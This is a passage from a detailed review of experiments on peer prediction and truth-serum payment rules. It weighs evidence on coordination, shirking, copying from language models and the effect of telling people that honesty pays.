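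Among workers who had seen the number 60, the average count was off by 5.6 under flat pay, 3.3 under output agreement and 0.8 under the Peer Truth Serum. The improvement over flat pay was statistically significant for the Peer Truth Serum (p = 0.009) but not for output agreement (p = 0.13).

Both peer rules had uninformative equilibria. Under output agreement, everyone could have written 60, a number they had all just read. Most workers cannot have done this, because if the others averaged 34, only about 13% writing 60 would have produced the error of 3.3. Under the Peer Truth Serum, everyone could have written 10, for example, and collected the larger bonus. Instead, the answers peaked at the true count.

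The exact errors deserve some caution because each version collected at most about 100 answers. When Faltings and colleagues repeated the flat-pay version with a payment of only $0.01, the error among workers who had seen the number 60 fell from 5.6 to 2.8. It is hard to see why paying people less would make them count better, so much of that difference may be noise. The experiment is good evidence that workers didn't coordinate on an arbitrary number, but it is only an indirect measure of how many were honest, because it measured the accuracy of the average answer and not each worker's strategy.

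### Labels from a guessing game

The ESP Game offers evidence on a much larger scale. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish) reports that 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for 293,760 images in the game's first four months. Players were asked to think like their partner, not to describe the images.

The designers worried that a large group of players could agree to type "a" for every image. They paired players at random, started games only every 30 seconds so that friends could not get paired by logging in together, and rejected pairs with the same internet address. Once a pair had agreed on a word, it became taboo for that image, so later pairs had to find another. The designers also planned to add many recorded players if pairs suddenly began agreeing suspiciously fast.

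The labels described the images well in two checks. In the first, 15 people who had not played the game rated the first six labels for each of 20 images. On average, they said they would use 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it, and that 0.1 had nothing to do with it. In the second, another 15 people wrote their own descriptions of 20 images, and the three words they used most often for each image were always among the game's labels.

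The checks rule out widespread use of a constant such as "a", at least for the images they covered, but they do not show that players typed what they privately saw. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic point out in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encourages obvious labels, which add little because a language model can often predict them from the labels already there. A player who typed "lynx" for an Iberian lynx would pass every check. So the game avoided the uninformative equilibrium, but not the loss of detail that theory predicts for output agreement.

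### Why the results conflict

| | Candy game | Device counting | ESP Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reports | two | any whole number | any word of up to 13 characters |
| Same partners again | 20 or 30 rounds | no | up to 15 images |
| What people saw of others' reports | a summary of all claims | nothing | the agreed word and the taboo words |
| Payment | a table of every outcome, always visible | a rule in a few sentences | points for each match |
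| People whose reports could matter | two or three partners | one unknown worker from a crowd | one random partner |

Repetition probably doesn't fully explain why players coordinate on uninformative reports, because the ESP Game was repetitive too. Partners stayed together for a whole session, and 33 people played more than a thousand games each. Faltings and colleagues, however, attribute the coordination largely to repetition. Gao and colleagues also list repetition as a limitation, since fixed groups can sustain equilibria that don't exist in a single round, and they suggest that future experiments reshuffle the players every round.

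The two games gave players different feedback, though. In the candy game, partners could see when a player said M every time, work out her strategy and join in. In the ESP Game, a player's partner could not see that she was typing "a" at every image, because players never saw each other's unmatched guesses.

The number of possible reports probably matters as well. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes suggest in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* that this is one reason the workers who counted devices did not coordinate. With two candies, even a random guess at what the others have settled on is right half the time, but when the report can be any whole number, a guess is almost never right unless something makes one number stand out. The announced average made 60 stand out, yet few workers chose it, so the size of the answer space cannot be the whole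 explanation.

In a group of three, one player who always says M is enough to make honesty the worse choice for both of her partners when they hold G. Under the clown's original table, a player who holds G should say M once the chance that her comparison partner says M exceeds 0.478. If one of her two partners always says M and the other is honest, that chance is 0.67, and saying M pays 1.04 while saying G pays 0.60. In a large group, at least 21% of the others would have to say M every time to make M the better report. A third of the players in the experiment said M from start to finish, and if they were scattered at random, about 70% of the groups had at least one of them.

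The visible payment table must have helped players find the all-M equilibrium, since 1.50 was the largest number on the screen. But none of these experiments varied one feature while holding the others fixed, so no one can say how much of the difference each feature explains. The candy game is a reason for designers of payment rules to be wary of small fixed groups whose members can watch one another choose between a few answers. It is much less informative about strangers doing a single job.

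### A week of forecasts

*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) tested Correlated Agreement, the rule that subtracts agreement between different tasks. For seven days in October 2018, 891 Mechanical Turk workers gave probabilities for 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would pass $6,500 on a certain day. They could update their forecasts at any time.

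One group earned money according to the real outcomes at the end of the week. A second group received daily payments under Correlated Agreement and nothing for being right. Two more groups combined the methods. Both were scored on the outcomes, but participants in one also received daily peer-prediction payments, while those in the other only learned each day which quarter of the ranking they were in. To apply Correlated Agreement to probabilities, the experimenters sorted forecasts into ten bins.

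The two groups with daily peer payments came back more often and changed their forecasts more, but their accuracy did not improve. On a scale where a forecast scores 1 minus the squared distance from the outcome, the four groups averaged between 0.717 and 0.726, with no significant differences. All four averages were below the 0.75 that someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

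Lehmann's conclusion that the workers did worse than a random guesser and had no foresight is a little harsh. Always saying 50% would have scored better than they did, but picking probabilities at random would average only 0.67. Averaging each group's forecasts also raised the score to about 0.80, so the reports probably carried some information, although a constant forecast could score that well if most of the outcomes went the same way. Lehmann also objects that the experimenters scored workers against averages from an earlier forecasting tournament. But Mandal and colleagues describe comparing each worker's reports with those of 100 other users, and using the tournament data to decide which pairs of forecasts counted as a match and to set the size of the payments.

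The experiment can show that people become more attentive when they receive daily payments based on their peers' reports, but not whether they reported what they believed, because nobody knows their beliefs and the experiment did not try to identify their strategies. A worker who updated often might have been following the news or guessing where the crowd would go. Low accuracy doesn't prove dishonesty, since an honest forecaster can be badly informed. A week is also a short time from which to draw conclusions about long-term forecasting, as Mandal and colleagues partly concede.

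### Newer tests, and whether truth is focal

Lehmann's 2025 review lists only the candy game and the forecasting experiment as tests of peer prediction proper, and lists no replication of either. *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) proposes a newer rule. People who answer "yes" win money if the share of "yes" answers exceeds an announced expectation, and people who answer "no" win if the share is lower. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels the bets, so the unanimous equilibria pay nothing.

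A pandemic health survey tested the rule with questions such as whether people had stood less than six feet from someone in a queue. More respondents admitted breaking the guidelines when paid under the rule than when paid a flat fee. The bets may have made people more honest, or some respondents may have bet on "yes" regardless of what they had done. There was no record of their actual behavior to distinguish these explanations.

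Cancelling the bets gives little protection in a large survey. If the announced expectation is 50% and everyone says "yes", nobody earns anything. But if 99% say "yes" and 1% say "no", the bets stand, and with stakes of $10 every "yes" earns $4.90. Among hundreds of respondents, at least one will almost always dissent. There is no sign in the survey that people discovered this, but a group that played repeatedly and saw the results might.

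*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) also bears on whether people expect honesty from one another. This laboratory experiment studied experts who want to appear well informed to an evaluator who sees the real outcome. Misreporting was pervasive even when honesty could be an equilibrium. The experiment does not test label-free elicitation, because the evaluator had an answer key, but it is further evidence that a truthful equilibrium is not always enough to make people report truthfully.

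*Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) tested focality more directly, with 159 subjects. Two workers each privately knew whether they were a "beginner" or an "expert", and their reports determined their tasks and pay. Honesty was a best reply whatever the other worker did, but so was claiming to be an expert. When both workers always claimed to be experts, they did better together, at the expense of a third player. The game had a truthful equilibrium and a more profitable dishonest one, much like the candy game, although it was not peer prediction.

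When the reports were called "Option A" and "Option B", both workers chose the expert option 61% of the time, and two thirds of the workers chose it in all ten paid rounds. When workers had to type "I am an expert" instead, for the same payments, the dishonest equilibrium became 39 percentage points less common, and only 17% of workers claimed to be experts every time. The share of beginners who reported honestly rose from 20% to 65%.

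Brown and colleagues also tried changing the incentives while keeping the neutral labels. They added a third option that made the false claim risky, so that it was no longer a best reply to whatever the other player did. The dishonest equilibrium became 11 points less common, but this change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The added risk cost a beginner only about five cents on average, so a stronger incentive might have had a larger effect.

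The candy game was deliberately designed to remove the stigma from misreporting, and these results suggest that this may also have removed much of what makes truth focal. Players who had to type "I received a gummy bear" might have behaved differently. However, workers in the expert game changed partners every round and still coordinated on the dishonest answer when the labels were neutral. Like the candy players, they saw everyone's actions after each round, and that seems to have been enough for them to coordinate without a fixed group.

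## Whether peer-based pay makes people do the work

The candy players only had to repeat what was on their screens, but a grader has to read an essay before she has a judgment to report, and the exam board pays her to read it. Economists call this work "effort" and the judgment it produces a "signal".

A grader lies if she reads an essay, thinks it should fail and writes "pass". If she writes "pass" without reading it, she is shirking rather than lying, because she has no judgment to misreport. A flat fee gives her no reason to lie, which helps explain why most candy players on flat pay were honest, but it also gives her no reason to read the essay.

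Shirking and lying can be hard to separate in practice. Baillon and colleagues, who proposed peer betting, assume in their model that people dislike both lying and admitting something embarrassing. Someone who would deny breaking a rule whatever she remembered gains nothing by trying to remember, so she doesn't try. Nobody in the model knowingly lies, because the people who would have lied don't try to remember.

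### A free signal that everyone shares

Suppose half of all essays deserve to pass, and two careful graders each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. Both are right on 64% of essays and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they grade different essays, their marks match half the time. Correlated Agreement therefore pays them 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average.

Suppose half of the essays run onto a third page, which anyone can see at a glance. If both graders pass the long essays and fail the short ones, they agree on every essay, and their marks on two different essays match half the time. They score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times as much, without reading anything. If length is unrelated to quality, half of their marks are wrong, but the board sees only that the graders agree on every essay.

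More skilful graders would not solve the problem. If graders who read are right with probability a, they score (2a − 1)²/2, which reaches 0.50 only if they never make a mistake. Even then they only match the graders who judge by length, and they do worse once the effort of reading is counted. Raising the payments doesn't help, because it raises both scores by the same proportion.

Reading is still an equilibrium if the effort is equivalent to losing less than 0.18 points per essay, since a grader who goes by length while everyone else reads scores zero. But if a share s of the other graders go by length, reading earns 0.18 × (1 − s) and going by length earns 0.50 × s. Going by length becomes the better choice once s passes 26%, even for someone who finds reading effortless. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 points per essay, the threshold is 19%.

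The example breaks the assumption that each agent gets only one signal per task, as the pumpkins on the porch did in the candy game. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives a general result about this problem, covering every payment rule that a designer can run with any group of three or more agents and without knowing how the signals are distributed.

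Their proof starts with two kinds of signal that a rule can elicit honestly, where the first pays at least as well as the second. In a grading task, the second could be the quality of the essay and the first something irrelevant, such as its length. Because the payments depend only on the reports, graders do at least as well by reporting length. If reading the essay takes any effort, they do strictly better by reporting length, even when the two signals follow exactly the same statistical pattern and earn the same payments.

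For every such rule, the shortcut pays better than the truth on some task, but not necessarily on every task. To use the shortcut, graders need a feature that they can all see, that varies from essay to essay, and that they expect one another to use.

### Spot checks

Most exam boards can afford to have a senior examiner re-mark some of the essays. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare two ways of using these spot checks. In both, the examiner re-marks each essay with probability p, and the board pays the grader for agreeing with her. For the remaining essays, the board pays either by a peer prediction rule or a constant amount.

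In the example, the peer prediction rule increases the number of checks needed, even though it uses more information. Suppose the examiner is always right, reading takes effort worth 0.05 points, and the board scores each checked essay as in Correlated Agreement, with the examiner as the other grader. A careful grader then averages 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 points on a checked essay, and a grader who goes by length averages zero.

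If the examiner re-marks a share p of the essays and pays a constant amount for the rest, reading is worthwhile when 0.30 × p exceeds 0.05, so she has to re-mark more than one essay in six. Reading is then each grader's best choice whatever the others do. If she uses Correlated Agreement for the unchecked essays instead, graders who all go by length earn 0.50 × (1 − p), while graders who all read earn 0.30 × p + 0.18 × (1 − p) − 0.05. The group does better by reading only when she re-marks at least 60% of the essays. She would have to re-mark 69% to stop grading by length from being an equilibrium.

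If the board multiplies every payment by ten, it has to check less than 2% of essays under constant pay but still 52% under the mixed scheme, because the peer payments reward the shortcut and the checks have to outweigh that reward.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that constant pay never needs more checks than the mixed scheme for any of the peer prediction rules they examined, if agents share a signal that they can observe without effort and whose possible values are equally common. They also assume that the designer wants to minimize checks and doesn't mind how much she pays out, which suits course credit better than wages. Reading must also predict the examiner's mark better than the shortcut does. If length predicted the mark perfectly, the board wouldn't need readers, and no amount of checking would make anyone read.

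The main question is whether graders would find and use the shortcut of coordinating on length. The theorem compares what each scheme needs to rule that out. If real graders never do it, peer payments might get them to read without any checks, whereas constant pay without checks never would.

In one design, peer comparison does extend the effect of staff checks to students the staff don't check. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Trusted staff check the students at the top, which gives those students reason to grade carefully. Students in each lower layer are rewarded by comparison with the layer above, so they have reason to grade carefully too. Truthful grading is then the only equilibrium, provided that the incentive at the top is strong enough and every student knows which layer she is in.

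### Betting on other people's answers

Testing whether people shirk under peer-based pay is hard because the experimenter must be able to tell whether they did the work. Baillon and colleagues found a way to do this in their first study of peer betting, which pays people when their answer is more common than an announced expectation.

In the candy example, the rule should reward kids for looking. Suppose the stake is a dollar and the announced share of M is 45%. A kid who looks and finds M expects the share to be 58.9%, so she gains 13.9 cents on average by betting on M. A kid who finds G expects 33.6% and gains 11.4 cents on average by betting against M. Looking is worth 12.5 cents on average, while a kid who bets without looking gains nothing on average. However, if a share T of the kids don't look and bet on M 45% of the time, the value of looking falls to 12.5 × (1 − T) cents for everyone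 else.

The participants were 210 US students recruited in May 2020 through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. In each of ten tasks, they saw a pair of boxes with partly known mixtures of yellow and blue balls. A virtual coin flip had made one box the "actual box", and they had to pick which. They could either count the zeros in a grid of zeros and ones to see one ball drawn from the actual box before picking, or skip the counting and guess.

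One group earned a flat £3.25. A second group started with £3.25, gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. In the third group, pay depended on what the other participants picked. For example, a participant who picked a box with an announced expectation of 60% gained 22p if 82% of the others picked it too.

Participants did much of the counting even on flat pay. Peer betting raised the probability of counting by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 27), or 14 points after controlling for characteristics such as age and gender. Paying for correct answers raised it by 23 points, so peer betting had nearly two thirds of the effect of an answer key.

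Once participants had seen a ball, they usually picked the box that the ball made more likely, however they were paid. The payments changed how often people did the work but had little visible effect on how honestly they reported what they saw.

The betting group could have earned more without counting. If 99% of them had picked the box with an announced expectation of 40%, each would have gained 59p, about three times what they could expect from honestly picking the actual box. Their picks show no sign that they tried this. Participants who skipped the counting chose the left box about as often as the announced figure suggested, as the theory predicts. But the flat-pay group did much the same even though their pay didn't depend on their picks, so the number on the screen may simply have guided people's guesses.

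The second study, the pandemic health survey, had no direct measure of effort, so Baillon and colleagues used response times. People took longer to answer when they were betting than when they were paid a flat fee. In the second week, though, a flat-fee group that saw the previous week's answers took about as long as the bettors, so some of the extra time may have gone into reading the additional numbers.

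### Scored against superforecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested a rule for rewarding forecasts that nobody can check. The rule divides forecasters into separate groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to another group's median forecast.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule can invite laziness. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that one member of the group always does the serious work, and expect that doing it themselves would lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains an equilibrium. That argument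 relies on a prize that requires everyone to agree, whereas under the rule the paper proposes, one diligent member of a large team barely moves the median.

In their main experiment, 1,284 participants from Prolific made forecasts in early June 2021 of ten quantities on June 30, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for five $100 prizes based on the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts came to those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group knew that the prizes would go to participants drawn at random.

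| | Not scored | Scored on outcomes | Scored against superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 433 | 423 | 428 |
| Median error, central forecast | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Median error, full range of forecasts | −0.32 | −0.61 | −0.51 |
| Median minutes spent | 37.1 | 41.5 | 43.8 |
| Median sources per question | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

The errors are in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. Both scored groups forecast better than the control group. Lehmann concludes that reciprocal scoring was less accurate than scoring on outcomes, though not significantly. This is true of the central forecast (p = 0.40), but on the full range of forecasts the difference was significant (p = 0.03).

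The differences in time and sources suggest that people worked a little harder for the prizes. These differences may understate the effect on shirking, because Karger and colleagues excluded 56 participants who finished in under 15 minutes.

The experiment is weaker evidence about peer-based pay than it looks, because the participants were not playing a game with one another. The panel's 17 superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, and nothing the participants did could affect their forecasts. If all 428 participants had agreed to write the first number that came to mind, they would have lost. Lehmann observes that participants may have treated the panel as a close stand-in for the truth. The experiment therefore resembles a spot check by a good but fallible examiner, and it suggests that being checked by such an examiner can motivate people almost as well as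 being checked against the truth.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's answers about the effects of Covid policies. Nobody knows the right answers, so the agreement between the teams could come from careful work or from similar first guesses.

### The peer truth serum in a classroom

In the device-counting experiment, the designer of the Peer Truth Serum fixed in advance which answers counted as rare, so workers could have gained by all writing the same rare number. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca removed this loophole in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (2016) by estimating how common each answer is from the workers' own reports on many tasks.

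Let R(x) be the share of all reports that give answer x. A worker who matches a randomly chosen peer on x receives 1/R(x) − 1, and a worker who doesn't match loses 1. In the paper's example, half of all reports are "a" and 30% are "b". A worker who always writes "a" gains 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, for an average of zero. Any other answer chosen without looking at the task also averages zero. But on tasks where "b" is correct, 75% of the reports are "b", so a worker who finds and reports that answer can expect 0.75/0.30 − 1 = 1.5.

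The rule pays nothing for blind guessing, but it is as vulnerable as Correlated Agreement to graders who judge essays by length. The two careful graders would average 0.68/0.50 − 1 = 0.36, and two graders who go by length would average 1.

Radanovic and colleagues tried the rule in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. After each of three quizzes, students could earn bonus points by correcting classmates' answers with the help of the official solutions. Three groups of students took turns receiving a constant bonus, a bonus for agreeing with a peer, and a bonus under the truth serum. The teaching assistants' corrections served as the answer key.

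The payment scheme made no significant difference in the first two quizzes, when each student marked four partial solutions. For the third quiz, the experimenters raised the number to ten. The 16 students paid under the truth serum got 6.9% of their marks wrong, compared with 10.5% for the 16 paid for agreement and 12.0% for the 14 on a constant bonus. The truth serum's error rate was significantly lower than that of agreement pay (p = 0.026) and barely significantly lower than that of the constant bonus (p = 0.0497).

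That pattern fits an effect on effort, since a longer job gives people more reason to skim. It could also be luck, because only one quiz out of three showed a difference. Within each quiz, each scheme applied to a different group of student volunteers, so the gap could have appeared just because one group was naturally more careful at marking.

In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Responsible Data Governance*, Timko, Niederstadt and colleagues (2023) report a larger field experiment in which clickworkers, people who do small online jobs, supplied data about themselves. According to Lehmann's review, the truth serum slightly but significantly improved data quality both in this experiment and in the classroom. Timko and colleagues themselves concluded more modestly that peer-based payments could produce good data and a good experience for the workers, but that quality did not necessarily differ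 between the two payment schemes they compared.

### Answers copied from a language model

Crowd workers can now paste a task into a language model and submit its answer, which is a far better shortcut than going by the length of an essay. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models on a text summarisation task. Software that detects machine-written prose does not help with tasks where workers only tick a box.

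Copying answers from a model gives workers a shared signal with little effort, because two workers who consult the same model will mostly agree. The copied answers may even be more accurate than a person's own, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know which of two replies people prefer, or what people find offensive.

The requester, the person who posts the tasks, can also consult a model. Zhang and colleagues have her generate her own model labels and then apply Correlated Agreement only among tasks with the same label. An exam board could handle essay length the same way, by comparing long essays only with other long essays.

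Suppose a model judges 80% of essays correctly, its errors are independent of the graders' errors, and it always gives the same verdict on the same essay. Two graders who copy it would score 0.50 under ordinary Correlated Agreement. If scores are computed only among the essays the model passes, the copiers score zero, because they always write "pass" and so agree just as often on different essays as on the same one. Two careful graders still score 0.115. This is lower than their original 0.18 because the model's verdict already contains some of what they know.

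Real models don't always give the same answer to the same query. If each query returned the model's usual verdict only 95% of the time, the requester's copy would no longer match the workers' copies exactly. The copiers would then score about 0.08 and the careful graders about 0.13.

How much protection this gives depends on the cheaters' strategy. Zhang and colleagues call a strategy naive if the worker reports honestly on some tasks and guesses or copies on the rest. Honest work pays better than naive strategies if, among tasks with the same model label, people's answers are more closely related to one another than copied answers are to each other or to people's answers. A more elaborate cheat might do the work and then combine her answer with the model's, for example by reporting "yes" if either answer is "yes". Making honest work pay better than this kind of strategy requires that copied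 answers add almost no information beyond the requester's label.

Zhang and colleagues tested these conditions on 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and on 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies that people had compared. They used five models, including GPT-4. The stricter condition generally failed because separate answers from the same model remained related. The weaker condition generally held when the requester used the same model as the cheaters. When the requester used a different model, the copied answers often kept much more of their correlation with people's answers.

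The detection test replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4's answers, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. The table below gives the probability that a randomly chosen real worker outscores a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The figures in brackets mark the worst tenth of the trials.

| Labels | Output agreement | Correlated Agreement | Correlated Agreement within model labels |
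|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred reply | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new method helped a lot with preferences between chatbot replies, but only slightly with the other labels, where ordinary Correlated Agreement already worked well. In most cases, the requester needed model labels for only half of the tasks to outperform ordinary Correlated Agreement.

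These cheaters were simulated and used the same model as the requester. The original workers counted as honest, although some may have been cheating too. Nobody was paid according to the scores, so the experiment tests whether the method can find shirkers, but not whether it would get them to do the work.

Better models may also make honest work harder to reward. In the essay example, if the model were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, the careful graders' score would fall from 0.115 to 0.034. The requester would have to pay more than three times as much per point to give them the same incentive to read the essays.

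## How the payment is described and understood

Paying graders more per point helps only if they know what earns points. A grader sees what the board tells her and the money she gets, but not the formula that connects her marks to the money. An experimenter can therefore vary three things separately: the payment rule, the explanation of the rule, and a truth-pays statement, which tells people that honesty will earn them the most without explaining how the payments work.

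Participants in the candy game and in peer betting learned exactly what each outcome would pay. In most tests of the Bayesian truth serum, the experimenters calculated the scores in the background and told participants little except that honest answers would pay better.

Lehmann uses the term "intimidation method" for telling people that honesty pays without explaining the payment formula, and argues that these experiments test the effect of that statement rather than the truth serum. People who know only that honesty pays will behave the same way whatever formula the experimenters use, even if they use none, so more honest answers show that people believed the statement. Prelec himself suggested reassuring respondents instead of explaining the formula to them.

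The argument is strongest when participants never see their scores, because participants who see what each answer earns as they go can learn something about the payment rule.

### A survey with invented names

In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to know them was exaggerating, careless or mistaken. Participants also predicted how many others would recognise each item, as the truth serum requires.

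In the first experiment, 133 people judged 72 items. Some heard that a method "recently invented by an MIT professor" rewarded honest answers, and that the top third of scorers would each win $25. In the control group, a random third won $25. Within each group, some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Nobody saw a score until the end. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that participants may have responded only to the claim that honesty paid.

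In the second experiment, which had 117 students and 60 items, participants under the truth serum saw after each item what "recognise" and "don't recognise" had each earned. They were still told beforehand that telling the truth pays. The control group earned a flat 25 cents per item, and the bonus for claiming to recognise an item was also 25 cents.

| Share of items claimed | Control | Control with bonus | Truth serum | Truth serum with bonus |
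|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, real items | 58% | 71% | 57% | 57% |
| First experiment, invented items | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment, real items | 58% | 77% | 54% | 56% |
| Second experiment, invented items | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum groups claimed far fewer invented items, and the bonus had little effect on them. The two experiments had such similar results that the statement could account for most of the effect in both.

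One result from the second experiment is harder to explain that way. Among participants who had both the truth serum and the bonus, claims to recognise invented items fell by an estimated 18 percentage points over the survey. The statement stayed the same throughout, so they probably learned from the payments. Someone who claimed to recognise every item would have averaged 8 cents an item, while the group averaged 35 cents.

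Participants still claimed to know some invented items under every incentive. Under the truth serum, 54% claimed to know the language term "interjunction", and 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Weaver and Prelec think many of them believed they had come across these before, in which case their answers were truthful but wrong.

Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to be honest. All 70 participants in this experiment earned 15 cents for each item they claimed. Those who signed the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% under the truth serum. However, the truth serum group also saw its payments after each item, so the experiment did not compare the two statements alone.

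### Scores without a promise

Weaver and Prelec ran a third experiment to separate the effect of the payments from the effect of telling people that honesty pays. They told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, without asking for honesty or saying that it paid. After each item, a screen showed what each of the two possible answers had earned.

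These participants claimed 19% of the invented items overall, compared with 24% in the earlier control group and 13% in the earlier group that had also received a statement. They became less likely to claim invented items as the survey went on. In the last 15 items, they claimed fewer than either earlier group, but only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

Lehmann treats this experiment as the main evidence for the truth serum itself. It shows that people can learn to give better answers from payments that nobody has explained. But the evidence is weak, because the final comparison uses about five invented items per person and the significance test treats each person's answers as independent.

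The experiment also differed from the game that the theory describes. Weaver and Prelec did not ask the 27 participants for predictions, and they set the payments using the final scores of the truth serum group in the second experiment, so the participants could not change the payment for each answer. If all of them had claimed every item, each would still have lost money on the invented ones, as with an answer key. The experiment therefore shows that individuals can learn from scores based on honest answers, but not that a group would learn to answer honestly if its own answers determined the scores.

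### Votes to give money away

Weaver and Prelec's last experiment tested whether people would say truthfully how they would vote if money were at stake. Participants voted on whether to give $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US agency that funds arts projects. In one group the majority's decision was binding, and 44% voted to give. In a second group, whose vote was hypothetical, 76% did. (Lehmann puts this figure at 77%.) A third group also voted hypothetically, but was told that truth-telling pays and was paid based on the truth serum. There 47% voted to give, close to the real vote. In a fourth group, which had first practised with the scores on a recognition survey, 50% voted to give.

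The statement must have changed these votes, because the scores favoured the opposite answer. In the third group, a vote to give earned +0.35 and a vote against earned −0.10, since more people voted to give than the group had predicted. Participants could not see these scores when they voted. If they had, they would have had a reason to vote for giving, which would have moved the result away from the real vote. The theory says that honesty earns the most on average, given what each person believes, but not necessarily on every question, so these scores are consistent with it. But the change in votes supports Lehmann's argument that the statement can work whatever the rule pays.

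The experiment had only 114 people across four groups, so a remaining bias of 10 percentage points could easily have gone undetected. Also, only the two truth serum groups had to predict how others would vote, and thinking about this may have made some participants more realistic about their own votes.

Barrage and Lee (2010) had run a similar laboratory test in *A penny for your thoughts*. They called their version of the truth serum "faith-based" because they told participants its purpose but not the theory behind it. Lehmann reports that, averaged over two public goods, 81% voted to donate when the vote was hypothetical, 66% when it was hypothetical but came with the truth-pays statement, and 40% when it was real. The statement removed a little over a third of the bias, compared with about nine tenths in Weaver and Prelec's experiment.

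According to Lehmann, warning people that hypothetical votes tend to be too generous worked about as well as the truth-pays statement. The statement also affected only women and inexperienced participants. Weaver and Prelec suggest that the two experiments may have had different results because their instructions differed. That is plausible if the instructions are what people respond to, but then a designer cannot count on the larger effect.

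### Coins, dice and confessions

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) asked thousands of Mechanical Turk workers to flip a coin five times in private and report the results. Workers earned a cent for each head they reported. Those in one group also read that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would win 50 cents. They never saw the scores.

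Honest reports should be about 50% tails. The control group reported 43% and the group with the statement 47%, so the statement closed a little over half of the gap. With 3,854 workers, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The truth serum itself could hardly have caused it. The rule relies on people treating their own answer as evidence about other people's answers, and one coin flip is not evidence about another. If everyone were honest and predicted half heads, heads and tails would both score about zero, so the rule would give nobody a reason to tell the truth. Lehmann similarly objects that everyone already knows how coins behave, so workers did not even need to flip one.

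In a second experiment, workers reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. One group saw the current score beside each possible answer before choosing. Frank and colleagues compared each group's reports with those expected of fair dice, using a statistic that is near zero when the two match. The statistic was 387 for the control group, 148 for the group given only the statement, and 101 for the group that also saw scores. The two truth serum groups did not differ significantly in the rolls they reported. Frank and colleagues concede that the statement's effect may come from "nothing more than the threat of an honesty measuring algorithm".

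Visible scores had a larger effect in Frank and colleagues' third experiment, where workers chose their own pay for a short quiz, from 10 cents to a dollar. Workers who saw the scores were more likely to ask for 80 cents and less likely to ask for the full dollar. The researchers take this as a sign of better information, but nobody knows what the honest answers were. People who see scores beside the options before choosing can also just pick the option with the highest score.

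*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw and colleagues, 2011) compared 14 ways of motivating workers, including payment for accuracy, penalties for disagreement and the truth serum. Lehmann reports that telling workers that the truth pays produced more accurate ratings than paying them directly for accuracy. Paying for accuracy already makes honesty profitable, so the advantage more likely came from how workers perceived the task than from stronger incentives.

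John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had used questionable research practices or committed fraud. They sent some respondents a link to Prelec's paper and an assurance that the method rewarded truthful answers. They paid the rewards to charities to keep the respondents anonymous. According to Lehmann, the assurance slightly increased the number of admissions. The increase probably reflects more honesty, since few researchers would falsely confess to misconduct, but nobody could check the answers.

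Two of the studies in Lehmann's review found little or no effect. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages, and got the same answers with the truth serum and its statement as with a flat fee. When the researchers preselected an answer, the statement made people slightly less likely to keep it. Philipp Schoenegger had found that a truth-pays statement changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions. Schoenegger and Steven Verheyen (2022) used different questions and found no effect in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal reviews before the researchers collect the data.

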